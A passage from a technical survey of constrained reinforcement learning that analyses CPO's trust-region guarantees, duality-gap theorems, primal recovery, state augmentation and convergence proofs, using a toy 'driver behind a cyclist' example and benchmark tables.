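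Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy feasible if the first one is. It requires the predicted cost plus the error bound to stay within the limit. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an advantage of 0.1, the error bound is about $1400\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}}$. A policy whose cost is 5 below the limit could then change by a KL divergence of at most 0.000013, even if its predicted cost stayed the same. Achiam and colleagues chose a trust region instead because it allows larger steps.

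Later trust-region methods have the same difficulty with discounting. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to limit how often a run's total cost exceeds a threshold. Their bound on the expected cost contains the same factor, $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor for costs. They acknowledge that the bound loosens as $\gamma$ approaches 1 unless $\delta$ shrinks too. Their main experiments don't discount costs, so $\gamma=1$ and the factor is infinite. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, prove a similar bound for their method, C-TRPO, which modifies the KL divergence by adding a term that grows near the cost limit. This gives a smaller effective $\delta$, but the bound still depends on the discount factor.

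### From the theorem to the code

The update problem in Proposition 2 is too expensive to solve for a neural network. The code replaces the reward and the cost by linear functions of the parameters and the KL divergence by a quadratic:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \nabla J_R(\theta_k)^\top\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta_k)-d+\nabla J_C(\theta_k)^\top\Delta\le0,\qquad \tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta,$$

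where $\Delta=\theta-\theta_k$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence at $\theta_k$. With one constraint, this problem has a solution in closed form. CPO calculates the multiplier from scratch at each update, so it avoids the lag of a multiplier that starts at zero and has to grow.

A policy that satisfies a linearized constraint can still exceed the cost limit. In the running example, let $p$ be a logistic function of $\theta$ and start from $p=0.91$. The linearized step leads to $p\approx0.890$, where the cost is about 0.2025 and the limit is 0.2. To prevent this, CPO uses a line search to shorten the step until the update's original constraints, before linearization, hold on the sampled data. Here the predicted cost at $p\approx0.890$ is 0.203, which is over the limit, so the line search would shorten the step.

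CPO estimates the current cost, the advantages and the gradients from a batch of runs, partly with neural networks. Its line search uses the same samples, so it can't correct errors in them. For the larger robots, Achiam and colleagues had to discount the cost advantages more heavily than usual, because otherwise the estimated cost gradient was much too large and the algorithm took unsafe steps. Proposition 2 has no term for estimation error, and neither does Tangri and Calliess's version, as they point out.

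Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin to the cost to compensate for these approximations. In most of their experiments, the margin is the probability, predicted by another network, that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. They don't prove that this margin is large enough.

### When no update is feasible

Sometimes no policy in the trust region satisfies the approximate constraint. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step:

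$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\nabla J_C^\top H^{-1}\nabla J_C}}\;H^{-1}\nabla J_C.$$

This is the step in the trust region that reduces the linearized cost the most. Proposition 2 doesn't apply to it, since the update problem has no solution. The same derivation bounds the new cost only by the current cost plus an excess, and these excesses can accumulate over successive updates.

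For the driver behind the cyclist, the trust region allows $p$ to change by about $\sqrt{2\delta p(1-p)}$ per update. A run that starts at $p=0.95$ moves to 0.919 and then 0.892, with costs of 0.152 and 0.199, and approaches the optimum. It stays feasible because the predicted cost is a straight line in $p$ that lies above the true cost curve everywhere except at the current policy. (A policy with $p=1$ can't move at all, because it never pulls out, and any policy that sometimes does is at an infinite KL divergence from it.)

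At $p=0.2$, the cost is 0.64 and its slope is 0.4. To bring the linearized cost down to 0.2, $p$ must fall by 1.1, but the trust region allows only 0.057. CPO therefore takes a recovery step, which moves $p$ to 0.143 and lowers the cost to 0.61. Without the line search, which would shorten some of the steps, further recovery steps bring $p$ to 0 at the sixth update, and the policy is then stuck at the infeasible minimum. Proposition 2 does not cover any of these updates, even though each one did what it was designed to do.

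With $\delta=0.01$, the update problem has a solution only for $p$ above about 0.84. When $p$ is between 1/3 and that value, recovery steps lead toward the feasible policies, and when $p$ is below 1/3 they lead away. The proposition therefore gives a guarantee for runs that are already feasible or nearly so, but it doesn't establish where any run ends.

Recovery works better when the policy can choose its action probabilities separately in every state. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) proves that in a finite problem, repeatedly choosing the lowest-cost policy in the trust region brings the cost to its global minimum. The theorem assumes exact costs and a search over all policies. It doesn't apply to the driver, who uses the same $p$ for both actions. A driver who could learn to hold back specifically after holding back once would escape the trap. Neural networks also share parameters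 across states, so they have no such guarantee.

A policy can still earn little reward after it recovers. Wagner and colleagues give an example with a cost limit of zero. In the starting state, action $a$ leads to a second state, where repeating $a$ incurs a cost and choosing $b$ earns the reward. An agent that sometimes chooses $a$ in both states could become safe by learning to choose $b$ in the second, but avoiding the second state also reduces the cost. In this example, no later update makes the agent more likely to go there. If it went there in 10% of runs at the start, its reward can never exceed a tenth of the best safe reward.

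### How often CPO exceeds its limits

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a simulated point mass, four-legged robot and humanoid. In one task, the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe area. In the other, it collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in all five experiments, and almost exactly at it in the simpler ones. A multiplier method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end of training but exceeded it earlier. The four-legged robot, for example, stayed near its limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust.

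CPO also outperformed fixed penalties. For the same robot, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, while a weight of 5 produced a policy that earned no reward. The published curves are averages over five or ten runs, and most show the cost with the safety margin added. They support the claim that CPO nearly satisfies the constraints on average, but don't show how far individual runs exceeded the limit.

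Later benchmarks are less favorable. *CSPO* compares twelve methods after ten million training steps, with a cost limit of 25. Its table gives the average cost over the last 100 rounds of training for seven of the nine tasks.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 18.3 | 15.9 | 18.0 |
| Hopper | 28.1 | 23.2 | 7.1 |
| PointButton | 25.0 | 28.9 | 24.4 |
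| PointGoal | 26.9 | 24.8 | 23.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| CarButton | 33.3 | 34.8 | 23.4 |

CPO ended above the limit on four of these tasks, by between 8% and 33%. On CarButton it exceeded the limit by 8.3, which is serious for a designer who needs the limit to hold but small compared with the 140 that the theorem could allow. The averages also leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the data, so they exclude the worst results.

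Milosevic and colleagues also found that CPO ended training over the limit when they combined results from eight tasks. They attribute this to noisy estimates of the cost advantage and to the constraint affecting CPO's updates only near the boundary, so that the policy runs into it and oscillates. C-TRPO slows the policy down earlier. After a violation, it also keeps lowering the cost until it reaches 80% of the limit, because a policy that stops right at the boundary can get stuck there. C-TRPO ended below the limit in their combined results, but it exceeded the limit on three of the seven tasks above in the *CSPO* comparison, so the improvement isn't reliable.

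A cost limit of zero is even harder to meet. On four navigation tasks in which a robot had to reach a goal or push a box, Wagner and colleagues found that CPO's average cost was between 4.2 and 13, its average reward was negative, and between 77% and 93% of episodes were free of violations. CPO's updates were mostly perpendicular to the reward gradient or pointed against it, which suggests it spent much of its training in recovery. It did much better at controlling a hopping robot with a speed limit, where it had no violations and earned a high reward.

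Tangri and Calliess gave CPO a different task, to keep the probability that an episode's total cost exceeded a threshold at or below 2%. They assigned a cost of 1 to episodes over the threshold and 0 to the others. Averaged over the second half of training, the probability was 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1% in their three environments. CPO met the target in none of the 30 training runs in two of the environments and in 7% of training runs in the third. Such small probabilities are hard to estimate. With a true probability of 2% and 100 sampled episodes, the standard error is about 70% of the probability.

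### Recovery where the cost is flat or steep

*CSPO*, short for constraint-sensitive policy optimization, changes how hard a method pushes back toward the limit. With $g(\theta)=J_C(\theta)-d$, the shortest step that brings the linearized cost down to the limit is

$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{g(\theta)}{\|\nabla g(\theta)\|^2}\,\nabla g(\theta),$$

and its length is $g/\|\nabla g\|$. Where the cost is flat, a given violation requires a long step, and where it is steep, the same step would overshoot. CSPO therefore adds to an ordinary multiplier method a quadratic penalty with a weight of roughly $1/\|\nabla g\|^2$. The penalty acts only on violations, so it leaves the KKT points of the constrained problem unchanged.

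To check this design, *CSPO* measures how many training rounds its runs needed to get back below the limit. It compares violations with the smallest 30% of cost gradients to those with the largest 30%.

| Task | Flat | Steep |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Humanoid | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.2 | 7.5 |

Recovery was faster where the cost was flat, which is what the weighting is meant to achieve. But "flat" here means flat compared with the other violations in these runs, not necessarily close to a stationary point. The averages would leave out a run stuck at an infeasible stationary point, because a violation that never ends has no recovery time.

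The weighting doesn't help in the running example either. The slope of the cost is 0.1 at $p=0.30$ and 1 at $p=0$, so the penalty's weight is a hundred times larger near the peak than at $p=0$. Since the slope near the peak points the wrong way, the larger weight only moves the policy to $p=0$ sooner.

*CSPO* states that its method reaches an approximate KKT point of its surrogate problem in order $1/\varepsilon^6$ steps. The proof caps the multiplier and applies a general theorem for minimax problems. That theorem guarantees a nearly stationary point, but not a nearly feasible one. For example, if $p$ is a logistic function of $\theta$, a policy with $p$ close to 0 is nearly stationary for every multiplier up to the cap, but its cost is still 0.3 above the limit.

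## The zero duality gap theorem

In the running example, multiplier training failed because gradient ascent settled on a local maximum of the Lagrangian. If an algorithm could find the global maximum for any multiplier, would tuning the multiplier solve the constrained problem? Paternain, Chamon, Calvo-Fullana and Ribeiro prove the main result on this question in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. Their theorem concerns the best reward a feasible policy can earn, but doesn't show how to find a policy that earns it.

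For each multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, the dual function is the highest value of the Lagrangian:

$$q(\lambda)=\max_\pi\ \big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big].$$

A feasible policy has $J_C(\pi)\le d$, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. Every $q(\lambda)$ is therefore at least $P^\star$, the best reward of a feasible policy. The lowest of these upper bounds, $D^\star=\min_{\lambda\ge0}q(\lambda)$, is the dual value, and the duality gap is $D^\star-P^\star$. Minimizing $q$ is attractive because $q$ is always convex and has only one variable per constraint. Evaluating $q$ is hard, however, since each evaluation requires a globally optimal policy.

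### Why the gap is zero

By Theorem 1, $D^\star=P^\star$ if rewards and costs are bounded, Slater's condition holds, and the maximum is over all policies. The proof uses the best reward as a function of the cost limit $x$. Let $v(x)$ be the best reward of any policy whose expected cost is at most $x$, so that $v(d)=P^\star$.

Take two limits $x_1$ and $x_2$, with best policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and average their occupancy measures with weights $\mu$ and $1-\mu$. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so the average $\rho$ belongs to some policy. That policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows. Reward and cost are linear in $\rho$, so the policy earns the average of the two rewards at the average of the two costs. Hence

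$$v(\mu x_1+(1-\mu)x_2)\ \ge\ \mu\,v(x_1)+(1-\mu)\,v(x_2),$$

which means that $v$ is concave.

A concave curve lies on or below a straight line that touches it at $x=d$. Let $\lambda^\star$ be the slope of that line. It is nonnegative because a looser limit never lowers the best reward, and Slater's condition keeps it finite by ensuring that the curve extends to the left of $d$. Any policy $\pi$ then satisfies

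$$J_R(\pi)\ \le\ v(J_C(\pi))\ \le\ P^\star+\lambda^\star(J_C(\pi)-d).$$

Moving the last term to the left shows that no policy's Lagrangian at $\lambda^\star$ exceeds $P^\star$, so $q(\lambda^\star)\le P^\star$. Since $q$ is never below $P^\star$, it follows that $q(\lambda^\star)=P^\star$.

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proves that the equality also holds when the agent can't see the whole state. But it can fail when the constraint must hold under every plausible model of the environment. The worst model then depends on the policy, and *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) explains that this destroys the convexity the proof needs. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives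 an example with a positive gap, which closes when the model is known exactly.

### The right multiplier and the wrong policy

A zero gap does not mean that the optimal multiplier leads to a safe policy. Consider a problem with one state and one decision. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has neither, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that picks A with probability $x$ has the Lagrangian

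$$L(x,\lambda)=x-\lambda(x-0.5)=(1-\lambda)x+0.5\lambda.$$

The dual function is the larger of $1-0.5\lambda$ and $0.5\lambda$, and its minimum is 0.5, at $\lambda=1$. The best feasible policy has $x=0.5$ and also earns 0.5, so the duality gap is zero. But at $\lambda=1$ the Lagrangian equals 0.5 for every $x$, so a perfect optimizer given the optimal multiplier could return the policy that always picks A, at twice the permitted cost. With a slightly smaller multiplier it must return that policy, and with a slightly larger one it must return the policy that always picks B and earns nothing.

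The Lagrangian often has several maximizers at the optimal multiplier. For a fixed multiplier, maximizing it is an unconstrained problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. Constrained problems often have only randomized solutions, and these also maximize the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, so in such cases the maximizers include both kinds of policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument, as does *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, which calls the idea of simply solving the problem at the optimal multiplier "seriously flawed". *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021), by the four researchers who proved the zero-gap theorem, discusses the difficulty under the name "primal recovery" and describes it as a fundamental limitation of duality.

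People who apply the theorem can miss this. For example, *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) argues that the duality gap is approximately zero and concludes from this that its training algorithm converges to the optimal solution. By that reasoning, the policy that always picks A would also be optimal.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* simulates a nearly identical problem. When the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, as in most published methods, the policy keeps swinging between the two extremes. When the policy changes more slowly, it converges to the correct mixture. The post says its author had not seen a complete analysis of this reversed scheme. The reversed scheme wouldn't help the driver at $p=0$ in the running example, where raising the multiplier doesn't fix the problem.

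### Policies with parameters

Theorem 1 covers all policies, while a network can represent only some of them. To measure the difference, Paternain and colleagues call a family of policies $\pi_\theta$ $\varepsilon$-universal if for every policy $\pi$ there is a $\theta$ with

$$\max_s\int\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big|\,da\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

The network must come close to any chosen policy in every state at once. The integral is at most 2, a value it reaches when the two policies never choose the same action.

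Let $D^\star_\theta$ be the dual value when the maximum is over $\pi_\theta$ only. Theorem 2 gives

$$P^\star\ \ge\ D^\star_\theta\ \ge\ P^\star-(B_R+\lambda_\varepsilon B_C)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_R$ and $B_C$ bound the reward and cost of one step and $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter limit.

The last factor should be $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Paternain and colleagues correctly prove that the two occupancy measures differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, but converting occupancy into total reward requires dividing by $1-\gamma$ again, and their proof omits this step. Suppose an agent has two actions, earns 1 per step until its first mistake and earns nothing afterwards, with $\gamma=0.99$ and a constraint that is always slack. A network that gives each action a probability of at least 0.1% has $\varepsilon=0.002$. The best policy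 earns 100 and the network earns at most about 91, so the loss is at least about 9. The printed bound on the loss is 0.2, and the corrected bound is 20. Both bounds go to zero with $\varepsilon$, so the qualitative conclusion still holds, but the network has to be far more accurate than the theorem suggests. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) relies on Theorem 2 for a bound of the same form on problems with risk-averse constraints.

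Paternain and colleagues doubt that $\varepsilon$ is small in practice. They remark that most policies in the literature are not universal approximators of distributions, because the network usually outputs only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. Making the network larger doesn't help. For example, a robot that should pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time can't do so with a single bell curve over steering angles, because the most likely angle would be straight ahead.

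### The gap in the running example

The policy family for the driver behind the cyclist is limited in this way, because each policy must use the same $p$ for both decisions. To copy a driver who always repeats the first action, a policy would need $p=1$ after holding back and $p=0$ after pulling out. The best compromise is $p=0.5$, so $\varepsilon$ is 1.

For $\lambda>0$ the driver's Lagrangian is convex in $p$, so its maximum is either $1-0.3\lambda$, at $p=0$, or $0.2\lambda$, at $p=1$. The larger of these two values is minimized at $\lambda=2$, which gives a dual value of 0.4. The best feasible $p$ achieves a value of only about 0.109, so the duality gap is about 0.291.

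The driver can reach 0.4 by choosing $p$ at random once per episode, with probability 0.4 for $p=0$ and 0.6 for $p=1$.

| Driver | Reward | Cost (limit 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| $p=0$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $p=1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between them, once per episode | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Averaged parameter, $p=0.6$ | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| Best feasible $p\approx0.891$ | 0.109 | 0.2 |

Averaging the parameters instead keeps the reward at 0.4 but gives a cost of 0.56, nearly three times the limit, because the driver then switches halfway in 48% of episodes. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues likewise point out that, for networks, the guarantee for an average of policies does not apply to an average of weights.

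A driver that could remember its first action could reproduce the coin toss in a single policy by holding back with probability 0.6 at the first step and then repeating that step's action. Over all policies with that memory, the best feasible reward is 0.4, so the gap is zero, as Theorem 1 requires. Theorem 2 also holds here with no error, since $D^\star_\theta=P^\star=0.4$. But Theorem 2 compares the dual value with the best policy of any kind, and when $\varepsilon$ is large, the best policy that the driver can represent may be much worse.

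At $\lambda=2$, the only maximizers are $p=0$ and $p=1$. One breaks the limit, the other gets no reward, and neither is the best feasible policy.

### What Theorem 3 bounds

Paternain and colleagues also analyze dual descent, a multiplier method that in each round trains the policy to maximize the Lagrangian before it updates the multiplier. They write in their introduction that algorithms of this family "converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions". What Theorem 3 proves is that after a bounded number of rounds $K$,

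$$q_\theta(\lambda_K)\ \le\ P^\star+\frac{\eta B}{2}+\delta+\varepsilon',$$

with the lower bound of Theorem 2 on the other side. Here $q_\theta$ is the dual function for the parametrized policies, $\eta$ is the multiplier's step size, $B$ bounds the squared size of the constraint violation, $\delta$ is the error of the policy optimizer, and $\varepsilon'$ is a tolerance that the user chooses. The inequality contains no policy and no cost. It establishes that the multiplier is nearly optimal, which the always-A policy shows is not enough.

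On the running example, with exact maximization, $\lambda_0=0$ and $\eta=0.1$, the multiplier rises by 0.03 per round until it passes 2, then stays near 2. From then on, the dual value stays within 0.01 of 0.4, as the theorem guarantees. But the policy keeps jumping between $p=0$ and $p=1$, so someone who stopped training at an arbitrary round would have a 40% chance of deploying a driver that breaks the limit.

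Exact maximization is a strong requirement. Under Assumption 1, the policy optimizer comes within $\delta$ of the Lagrangian's global maximum for every multiplier $\lambda$. Paternain and colleagues justify this on the grounds that reinforcement learning algorithms perform well on ordinary tasks. But when gradient ascent is stuck at $p=0$, it falls short of the global maximum by $0.5\lambda-1$ for any $\lambda$ above 2. This shortfall grows without limit as $\lambda$ increases, so no $\delta$ satisfies the assumption. Even with the multiplier capped at 10, $\delta$ would have to be 4, ten times the best reward.

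Their experiment uses a small grid in which an agent must cross from left to right by one of two bridges. The shortest route uses the unsafe bridge, which the constraint requires the agent to avoid with 99% probability. The agent receives 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step spent elsewhere. When an exact shortest-path algorithm maximized the Lagrangian, the duality gap practically vanished. The gap shrank more slowly when each round used one policy gradient step instead. In both cases, the agent learned to use the safe bridge. Forcing the policy to act the same way within groups of neighboring cells widened the gap, and with the largest groups the agent couldn't learn the task.

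These results support Theorems 1 and 2, but the task hardly tests whether one can recover a good policy, because with a limit of 1%, always taking the safe bridge is nearly as good as the optimal policy, which takes the other bridge once in a hundred runs. A limit of 50% would have recreated the problem with actions A and B, in which always choosing the same action is far from optimal.

### Keeping the multiplier after training

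One reply is to stop looking for a single policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues start from a monitoring task in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Choosing between the permitted moves with equal probability solves the task, but no pair of multipliers makes it the only optimal policy. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the base as often as it can. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy stays at the corresponding site forever. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal.

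State augmentation gives the policy the multiplier as an additional input. During training, the algorithm samples many multipliers and trains the policy to maximize the Lagrangian for each one. After deployment, the policy's weights stay fixed, but the agent keeps updating the multiplier from the costs it incurs. The multiplier records past violations, and changes in it switch the agent between behaviors.

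Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost along the agent's actual path is then within the limit with probability 1, and that the average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ now bounds a single step's deviation from the limit. The theorem requires a strictly feasible policy, bounded rewards and unbiased estimates of each policy's performance, although an appendix relaxes the last condition. They state that the result doesn't deliver an optimal policy and that one can't stop the updates and keep the current behavior. In a test with four sites that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

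A constraint on a long-run average allows a bad start. In the problem with actions A and B, take $\eta=0.1$, one step per update and an initial multiplier of zero, as in the published algorithm. The agent picks A twenty times in a row before the multiplier reaches 1, then begins to alternate. The excess cost of 10 stays in the total, but its share of the average shrinks. A smaller $\eta$ brings the reward closer to the optimum but lengthens the bad start, to 200 steps for $\eta=0.01$. That may be acceptable for a radio transmitter with an average power budget, but it is harder to accept if A means driving into something.

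The theorem also needs a true maximizer for every multiplier the agent encounters. With such maximizers, the driver would alternate between $p=0$ and $p=1$ across episodes and achieve the full 0.4 at a cost of 0.2. If training had left the driver at $p=0$ for every multiplier, updating the multiplier after deployment would not help.

Much of the later work is on communication networks. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025) trains one policy for all network configurations and multipliers, and also gives guarantees for trajectories. The original method doesn't specify which multipliers to sample in training. Ko and Jeong (2026) choose them adaptively in *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*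 (2026) extends the approach to teams of agents, and the constraint violation vanishes as the multiplier's steps shrink or the policy class becomes more expressive.

### Making the multiplier determine the policy

Designers who need one fixed policy have to remove the ties. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, show when this works in supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples. Let $\ell(f)$ be the list of constraint values of a model $f$, which should be at most zero, and let $\phi^\star$ be the best feasible function of any kind. For every model $f$ that minimizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, they prove that

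$$\|\ell(f)-\ell(\phi^\star)\|_\infty\ \le\ C\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{\mu_0}\,(1+\|\lambda^\star\|_1)},$$

where $\nu$ is the model family's approximation error, $\mu_0$ measures how strongly the objective curves, and $C$ collects constants of the problem, including the number of constraints and how well conditioned they are. Because $\phi^\star$ is feasible, the right side also bounds the violation. Unlike Theorem 3, this is a statement about the trained model. The square root makes it a slow one, since a model family has to be a hundred times more accurate to shrink the bound tenfold.

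The proof requires constraints that are smooth and convex in the model's outputs, a strengthened Slater condition, and constraint gradients that are linearly independent at $\phi^\star$. Most importantly, the objective must be strongly convex in the outputs, so that the Lagrangian has a unique minimizer over all functions. Expected reward in a CMDP is linear in the occupancy measure, which corresponds to $\mu_0=0$ and an infinite bound. The result therefore doesn't apply to reinforcement learning without a change to the objective.

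Their experiment trained a network to predict reoffending, under the constraint that changing a person's recorded race or gender should barely change the prediction. The network violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations they plotted. Even so, the final model's violation was close to that of a random mixture of models from the run, and a richer model family reduced it by up to a factor of ten. Similarly, the convergence theorem in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) doesn't establish that the trained model is feasible, but the paper's experiments found feasible models.

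In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) supply the missing curvature in reinforcement learning by adding $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the reward. The Lagrangian then has exactly one maximizer for each multiplier. If the multiplier's regularized dual value is within $\Delta$ of optimal, that single policy's constraint violation is at most of order $\sqrt{\Delta/\tau}$. Its reward falls short of optimal by the same order, plus a term of order $\tau$ due to the added randomness.

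With actions A and B, the maximizer becomes

$$x=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-\lambda)/\tau}},$$

which is the correct 0.5 at $\lambda=1$. The tie is gone, but a small $\tau$ makes the policy sensitive to errors in the multiplier. At $\lambda=0.95$ the cost is 0.62 for $\tau=0.1$ and 0.99 for $\tau=0.01$.

This proof covers finite problems in which the policy can set its action probabilities separately in every state. An extension to log-linear policies requires an approximation error that shrinks with the fourth power of the target accuracy. For language models, *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that a dual method can find an optimal constrained policy up to a "parametrization gap", which again depends on how much the model can represent.

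The driver with a single $p$ shows why that qualification matters. For $\tau=0.1$ and $\lambda=2$, its Lagrangian with the entropy term still has two equally good maximizers, one within a millionth of $p=0$ and the other within a millionth of $p=1$. Entropy removes the tie between A and B because the policy can use any mixture of the two, whereas a single $p$ can't represent the mixture the driver needs.

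## Global convergence proofs for tabular and very wide network policies

In the example of the driver with a single $p$, gradient ascent can miss the global maximum of the Lagrangian. Researchers have proved that gradient methods do find it for some kinds of policy, the simplest being a tabular policy, which has separate action probabilities for each state. These proofs rule out getting stuck at $p=0$, but several of them cover only an average over the training run, so training can still end with a policy that breaks the limit.

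### Gradient domination

For a tabular policy, a small gradient can be evidence that the policy is nearly optimal. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove an inequality of this kind. Let $J$ be the expected reward, the negative of the expected cost, or the Lagrangian at a fixed multiplier, and let $\pi^\star$ maximize it. Training runs may start from a distribution of states $\nu$ that differs from the real one, and $J^\nu$ is the same objective measured from those starts. Then

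$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\Big(\max_s\frac{\rho_{\pi^\star}(s)}{\nu(s)}\Big)\,\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi-\pi)^\top\nabla_\pi J^\nu(\pi).$$

The last factor is the largest first-order improvement available by moving toward any other policy, and it is zero at a stationary point. The inequality is a form of gradient domination, meaning the gradient bounds the distance from the optimum. The ratio in the middle compares how often the optimal policy visits each state with how often training starts there. If this ratio is finite, every stationary point is a global optimum.

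The ratio appears because the gap on the left depends on the states $\pi^\star$ visits, whereas the gradient for a state is proportional to how often the current policy visits it. If the current policy never reaches a state, the gradient there is zero, however much the policy could gain by acting differently. Starting some runs in that state gives its gradient a positive weight.

In the running example, a tabular driver has three probabilities of holding back: $x$ at the first decision, $y$ after having held back, and $z$ after having pulled out. Its expected cost is

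$$J_C=x(1-y)+0.5\,(1-x)(1+z).$$

At $x=y=z=0$ the driver always pulls out, and the cost is 0.5. The slopes in $x$ and $z$ are 0.5, but neither probability can go below zero. The slope in $y$ is $-x$, which is zero because the driver never reaches that decision. Training can therefore get stuck at this point even when each state has its own parameter.

Training can also reach it from a policy that visits every state. Suppose all three probabilities start at 0.1 and follow the gradient of the cost with a step size of 0.1. After three updates $x$ is zero, and $y$ stops at about 0.12. If each run instead starts in one of the three states with equal probability, $y$ keeps rising. Once $y$ passes one half, holding back at the first decision lowers the expected cost, so $x$ rises too. The policy meets the limit of 0.2 after 54 updates.

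Without a constraint, changing the starts does no harm, because a single policy is optimal from every state. But whether a policy meets a cost limit depends on where runs start. If the limit of 0.2 applied to the average over all three starts, the best policy would need $x\ge0.8$ and would earn 0.2 from the ordinary start, half of what the real limit allows. Designers can avoid this by using the extra starts for the policy's gradient and measuring the limit from the ordinary start. They also need a simulator, or a robot they can place in any state.

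Small positive visit frequencies may not be enough. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions, only one of which leads toward a reward at the far end. If the policy chooses that action with a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. For $H=100$ that is about $10^{-12}$, while the policy falls short of the optimum by at least 12. If every step spent away from the far end has a safety cost of 1, the policy is also far from the lowest possible cost, but its gradient is too small for any practical stopping test to distinguish from zero.

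### Natural gradients

The natural policy gradient rescales the gradient according to how a change in the parameters affects the action probabilities. For a tabular softmax policy, which computes its probabilities from unrestricted numbers, this cancels the visit frequency. Each update becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\alpha A_t(s,a)\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage for whichever quantity the update is meant to increase, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Rarely visited states now change as fast as common ones.

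The table compares runs that only reduce the cost, all starting from a 10% chance of holding back in every state. The step size is 0.1 for the ordinary gradient and 1 for the natural gradient, so the update counts don't measure relative speed.

| Parameters | Update | Where runs start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single $p$ | Gradient | First decision | Stuck at a cost of 0.5 |
| One per state | Gradient | First decision | Stuck at a cost of 0.5 |
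| One per state | Gradient | All three states | Feasible after 54 updates |
| One per state | Natural gradient | First decision | Feasible after 11 updates |

With a single $p$, the natural gradient only rescales the slope, so the driver would still end at $p=0$. It also can't raise an action's probability from exactly zero.

Coverage is still necessary because the update uses the advantage in every state, and that advantage has to be estimated. At one point in the successful run, the driver holds back first in only about 6% of drives, and those drives provide all the data about what to do next. In a long chain of states, that fraction could be too small to measure.

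### Switching between reward and cost

Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, use natural gradients in a method without multipliers, called constraint-rectified policy optimization. Each update has three steps:

1. Estimate the expected cost for every constraint.
2. If every estimate is at most $d_i+\eta$, where $\eta$ is a tolerance, add the current policy to a list and take a step to increase the reward.
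3. Otherwise, choose any constraint whose estimate is too high and take a step to reduce that cost.

At the end, the algorithm returns a random policy from the list. For tabular softmax policies, Theorem 1 guarantees that after $T$ updates, with high probability, both the expected shortfall in reward and the expected violation are at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T},$$

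where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The expectation is over the random choice from the list, and $\eta$ has the same order as the bound.

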